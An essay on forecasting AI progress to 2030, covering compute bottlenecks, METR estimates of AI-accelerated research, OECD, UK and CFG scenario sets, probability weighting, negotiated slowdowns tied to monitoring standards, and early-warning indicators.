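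Past data can't refute this argument, because research staff and compute have grown together at the leading companies. Nobody has yet seen what happens to algorithmic progress when research labour grows tenfold and compute barely grows. In Greenblatt's formula, more labour always helps, however little compute there is. A formula with a strict compute bottleneck could fit the same history and predict that the acceleration will soon stop.

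Limits in the measurements also support Erdil's case. The AECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that this could make it overstate progress. Models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, so AI may still lack some of the judgement that research needs. METR also noted that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the later acceleration was a return to a normal pace.

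One argument for a short wait is that estimates of the speed-up rose quickly. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated a doubling of the pace of progress and saw no bottleneck ahead. It said it might have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates had recently risen further, AI was taking over more research tasks, and AECI scores had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

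Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the automation of research. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and full automation could be close by the end of that year. But the remaining tasks are probably the hardest, which weakens this forecast. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant in October 2026, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The share of work that AI assists with can rise smoothly while the share it can do alone stays low.

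Someone who expects a long wait can accept that Anthropic's progress has doubled, because *x* may still be well below 1. The disagreement is about whether *x* will reach 1 before compute growth slows. If it doesn't, algorithmic progress eventually becomes proportional to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model, but at a higher level. If *x* reaches 1, that proportionality breaks down and progress could keep accelerating even during a chip shortage.

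The current evidence favours a value below 1 that is rising, but it can't show where the rise will stop. A slowdown in research compute would be a much better test than another year of rapid growth in every input, because the two sides would make clearly different predictions about the AECI only in a slowdown.

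## Exploratory scenarios and what they can show at longer range

Research feedback may or may not become self-sustaining before growth in compute slows, and AI in 2030 would be very different depending on which happens. A forecaster who has to name one date must assume one outcome, but exploratory scenarios can cover both, along with other possibilities, so that planners can check whether their plans would work in each.

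### What will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a target

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a chosen target. Each category has two types, listed in FoAM's *scenario methods*.

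- **Predictive:** forecasts and what-if scenarios. METR's date for month-long tasks is a forecast, while Whitfill and colleagues' projection under slower compute growth is a what-if.
- **Exploratory:** external scenarios, about things the user can't control, and strategic ones, about what could follow from the user's own choices.
- **Normative:** preserving scenarios, which reach the target within existing structures, and transforming ones, which change those structures.

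The same event can belong to different types for different users. A halt to large training runs is external for a British health official but strategic for OpenAI.

### Building a set of scenarios

Bishop, Hines and Collins counted 23 variations of scenario technique in *The current state of scenario development* (2007). Many follow a similar sequence, which two recent AI projects illustrate.

A team begins with a focal question, the problem that the scenarios should help with. In the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the question is how AI could develop by 2030. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them. The health department later narrowed the question to how the health and care system would deploy and govern advanced AI. It therefore used only the three scenarios in which AI progress stays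 fast, which can't show whether a plan would fail if progress slowed.

The team then lists the factors that could change the answer and keeps those that are both important and hard to predict. CFG, a European think tank, started with 25 and kept nine. It dropped causes such as chip shortages, which work mainly through another factor, and consequences such as job losses. Keeping them would have produced scenarios that looked different but described much the same future.

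Next, the team combines the factors. CFG treated its nine factors as yes-or-no questions, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible futures, and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research. Ruling out one pair of answers like this removes a quarter of the futures, or 128. Each such rule is a claim about how the world works, and a mistaken one removes possible futures before anyone has examined them.

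The Government Office for Science built its original five scenarios in 2023 in a similar way, with help from more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office split job losses from AI adoption, making six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5. The new set describes five of the 15,625 possible combinations.

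Finally, planners test a policy against every scenario, looking for conditions where it fails and for actions that help in several futures. The office also recommends adding shocks, such as the end of a trend that everyone expected to continue.

### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They interviewed nine technical experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and used evidence up to October 2025. The scenarios differ mainly in the pace of progress. In variants of each scenario, some abilities improve faster or more slowly than others, as in "Forgetful AI", where memory improves slowly.

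They scored AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. If progress stalls, these scores stay the same through 2030, and if it accelerates, they reach 5 by then on every ability except the two physical ones. To make the scenarios more concrete, the researchers also extrapolated task time horizons. The table gives their figures for software tasks at 50% success, converted from 24-hour days into hours of human work.

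| Scenario | Assumption about growth | Task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 48 hours | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 576 hours | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than 730 hours | Cost of DNA sequencing |

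The stall and acceleration scenarios differ in how the same few drivers develop. In the stall, larger models bring little further gain, reasoning training doesn't carry over from mathematics and coding to other work, and developers run short of money, data or new ideas. In the acceleration, scaling continues to bring gains, researchers find new methods, and AI contributes more and more to its own development.

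Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the last row relatively arbitrary, but the accelerated scenario's date depends heavily on it. By their calculations, the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The scenario is useful for asking what such AI would mean, but its date gives almost no information about when such AI will arrive.

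The OECD paper's stall scenario was out of date almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as the paper, and even the low end of METR's interval for the model, five hours, exceeds the scenario's figure for 2030. Progress on this measure can no longer plateau at its 2025 level, although it could still stall at a higher one.

The model was also ahead of the "continues" path, which reaches 576 hours in mid-2030 and, worked backward, implies a little over three hours for February 2026. METR's central estimate was 12 hours. Starting from there, progress would reach 576 hours in the spring of 2029 at the long-run doubling time of 207 days, or in early 2028 at the recent doubling time of 129 days. Progress could therefore slow considerably from its present pace and still match the scenario that assumes no slowdown. A planner using the scenarios now should keep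 their four shapes but restart them from current capabilities.

### The UK's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science published its new set of scenarios in June 2026, after working with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology department. The scenarios vary in more than the pace of AI progress, so two futures with equally capable AI can differ greatly in who controls it and what happens to jobs.

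| Scenario | Capability | Wide access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is the lowest the office considers plausible for 2030, so even in Slow Burn, AI is much more capable than in 2026. Limited compute, scarce data for specialised work and the limits of current designs slow progress in that scenario. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts chip supplies. In Take-Off, automated research lets AI improve itself rapidly, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

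Both slowdowns begin after 2028, so capability scores from 2027 could look much the same whether the world is heading for Slow Burn or Take-Off. Telling the two scenarios apart that early requires tracking the drivers of progress.

The set leaves out some scenarios a planner might want. None combines highly capable AI with low adoption, although the office accepts that this could happen. That combination resembles the situation so far, in which AI has progressed rapidly with little visible effect on the economy. The office reports that only about a quarter of UK firms use AI. No scenario combines the fastest progress with secure AI either, so officials can't use the set to separate the effects of speed from those of losing control.

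The evidence since June has mostly favoured the faster scenarios. In the slow ones, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, yet AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. METR's evidence of AI-assisted acceleration at Anthropic makes the mechanism behind Take-Off, the fastest UK scenario, more plausible. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, so even Take-Off is slower than some published forecasts. To test a plan against the extreme case, an official would need to set Take-Off at least a year earlier.

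Other evidence still fits Slow Burn. AI models still do poorly at open-ended work such as designing useful evaluations, as they do in that scenario. Hyperscalers also increasingly depend on borrowed money, which makes the scenario's 2028 market correction easier to imagine.

CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, finished in April 2025, shows how quickly details tied to specific dates can fail. In its "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, models still make basic reasoning errors, and US investment stalls. Investment instead rose by about 70% a year, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. Progress could still plateau, but later than in CFG's scenario.

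### One detailed path

*AI 2027* follows a single course of events almost month by month and splits only near the end, when the leading company either slows down or races on. Its authors have said that 2027 was their modal, or single likeliest, year when they published it. This is compatible with expecting a later date. If 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the mode, but there is an 80% chance that the event comes in another year or never.

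Describing a single path lets the writer work out how one development causes the next, and the detail makes errors visible. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the scenario's pace because it contained numbers and dates, which a forecast like "AI progress slows" lacks. But readers see no equally vivid account of a world in which research feedback stays weak, so they may prepare for only one future or, if its dates slip, dismiss the whole idea.

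### The dispute over probabilities

Neither the OECD nor the UK scenarios include probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues considered the uncertainty too great to assign them. The Government Office for Science goes further and argues that planners can't resolve deep uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. Sarma and colleagues want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, rather than debate precise probabilities.

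Without guidance on how to divide their attention, readers may treat all the scenarios as equally likely. Progress stalls or slows in two of the OECD's four scenarios and two of the UK's five, so equal weights would make a slowdown 50% likely in one set and 40% likely in the other, only because the teams wrote different numbers of scenarios. CFG said it was not unlikely that powerful open models would exist without large-scale misuse, but it left those futures out because misuse matters more to policy. Weighting its scenarios equally would therefore exaggerate the danger.

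The nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected capabilities in 2030 to match "slows" or "continues", though they found a wide range of outcomes plausible. The interviews took place before the results of 2026, and nine people are too few to support percentages, but as a guide to likelihood their views are still more useful than weighting the scenarios equally.

Adding a percentage to each scenario causes a different problem. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because all the details have to come true. If a scenario depends on six independent developments, each with an 80% chance, the whole scenario has a 26% chance (0.8⁶). Real developments aren't independent, so nobody can do this calculation properly for Take-Off. Giving it a 15% probability would suggest knowledge that its authors don't have.

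Planners can avoid much of the dispute by attaching probabilities to simple, checkable events and by asking how precise they need to be. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of damage in a take-off, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 5%. An official who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts it at 40% should both buy it. Their disagreement matters only for measures whose threshold lies between 10% and 40%. An official who refuses to state a probability still makes a judgement, since deciding not to buy the safeguard implies a chance below 5%.

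### Does scenario work improve judgement?

The experimental evidence is limited and mixed. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reported that people who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which should usually help because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf's *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) found that scenario planning made management students less likely to change a decision because of the problem's wording.

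In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that when experts imagined in detail how various political futures might come about, they raised their probabilities for so many of them that the totals came to well over 100%. The exercise had made each future easier to imagine, and the experts mistook that ease for evidence that it would happen. Open-minded experts, who otherwise forecast better, were especially prone to this.

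Together, these results suggest that scenarios help people who are too sure of one future but worsen the estimates of people who already take many seriously. Anyone who gives probabilities after a scenario exercise should at least check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%.

None of this shows that scenarios help organisations make better decisions. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its earlier scenarios and regularly ask for them, which is evidence of demand. To measure the benefit, a government could give comparable teams the same planning problem, let only some of them use scenarios, and later compare how well their plans held up. But long-range decisions take years to judge, and few organisations would run the experiment.

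### Deliberate slowdown

Forecasters can estimate growth in compute from past data because companies have bought chips for years, but they have no comparable record of governments or AI companies jointly deciding to hold back AI development. The chance of such a decision depends on politics, fear of rivals and what people expect AI to do next.

The three scenario sets differ widely in how they treat policy as a cause of slower AI progress. Hobbs and colleagues mention deliberate policy as one of several possible causes of a stall. The UK set excludes action by the UK government and attributes its slowdowns to shortages, technical limits and conflict. One of the CFG set's nine core parameters is a binding agreement in which at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, restrict the development of the most advanced models. The CFG set is therefore the best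 suited of the three to planning for a negotiated slowdown.

In OpenAI's November 2026 post on pretraining loss, Jakub Pachocki suggested tying a slowdown to measurements. Developers would agree on a limit, based on loss and other measures, and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One such standard might be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Once they met that standard, developers would agree on the next limit.

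Under this rule, developers cross the limit when the trend reaches it or when monitoring is ready, whichever is later. Pachocki named no figure for the limit. If it were a loss of 0.70, developers would reach it from 0.76 in about five months at the rate since February 2026. If monitoring took two years to be ready, they would then have to wait another 19 months, which could not be predicted from the loss curve. Pachocki thinks pretraining could see an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027 and doubts that alignment and monitoring research will keep up, so he evidently expects the limit to hold developers back.

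A limit on loss alone would miss the large capability gains that come from reasoning and later training. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, loss barely changed, but METR's task time horizon rose 90-fold, from four minutes to about six hours. Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that losses are hard to compare because developers use different test data. If companies agree to a limit, forecasters should therefore check which measures it covers before predicting slower capability gains.

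Forecasts can also change the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if they do, and that a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. If publishing the forecast alarms governments enough to make a slowdown 50% likely, the overall chance falls to 35%. A government could instead conclude from the same forecast that a rival is about to win, which would make a slowdown less likely. Publishing the two conditional figures and the chance of a slowdown, rather than only the 47.5%, lets readers see this dependence and update whichever figure has changed.

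### Early-warning indicators

An early-warning indicator is something observable that should develop differently in different scenarios. It lets planners use short-range forecasts, which are more reliable, to learn which long-range future is becoming more likely.

An indicator's value depends on how much its probability differs between scenarios. If it is equally likely in each, observing it doesn't help tell them apart, however dramatic it looks. Suppose a result has a 60% chance of appearing within a year if AI is heading for a take-off and a 20% chance if present trends continue. Seeing it triples the odds of a take-off relative to continuation. Not seeing it halves the original odds, because its absence has a 40% chance in the first case and an 80% chance in the second.

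The evidence on each driver suggests some candidates.

| Indicator | Points towards a slowdown | Points towards a take-off |
|---|---|---|
| New data-centre sites and the credit for them | Builders start fewer sites, or lenders withdraw | Construction continues (weak evidence, since it also fits steady progress) |
| A company's capability growth compared with its compute growth | Both slow together | Capability speeds up while compute growth stays the same or falls |
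| Open-ended tasks that people have to judge | Results stay poor while checkable tasks improve | Results improve quickly too |
| Limits on development | Developers adopt a shared limit that outsiders can check | Companies or governments reject limits and race |

Planners can ask forecasters how likely each one is to pass a stated value within six or 12 months. These questions settle soon enough to show who forecasts well, and a surprising answer gives planners a reason to revise their weights before 2030.

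Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results will trigger a reassessment. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that more automation may not speed up progress, because companies may need it just to maintain the present pace. The share of automated work is therefore a better trigger when combined with a measure of how fast capability is growing.

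A trigger also has to come early enough for people to act on it. If the task time horizon doubles every 129 days, a model that can do two weeks of human work (80 hours) comes about four and a half months before one that can do a month of it (167 hours). A government that needs 18 months to prepare for the one-month model would have to start 4.2 doublings before it arrives, when the time horizon is about nine hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026.
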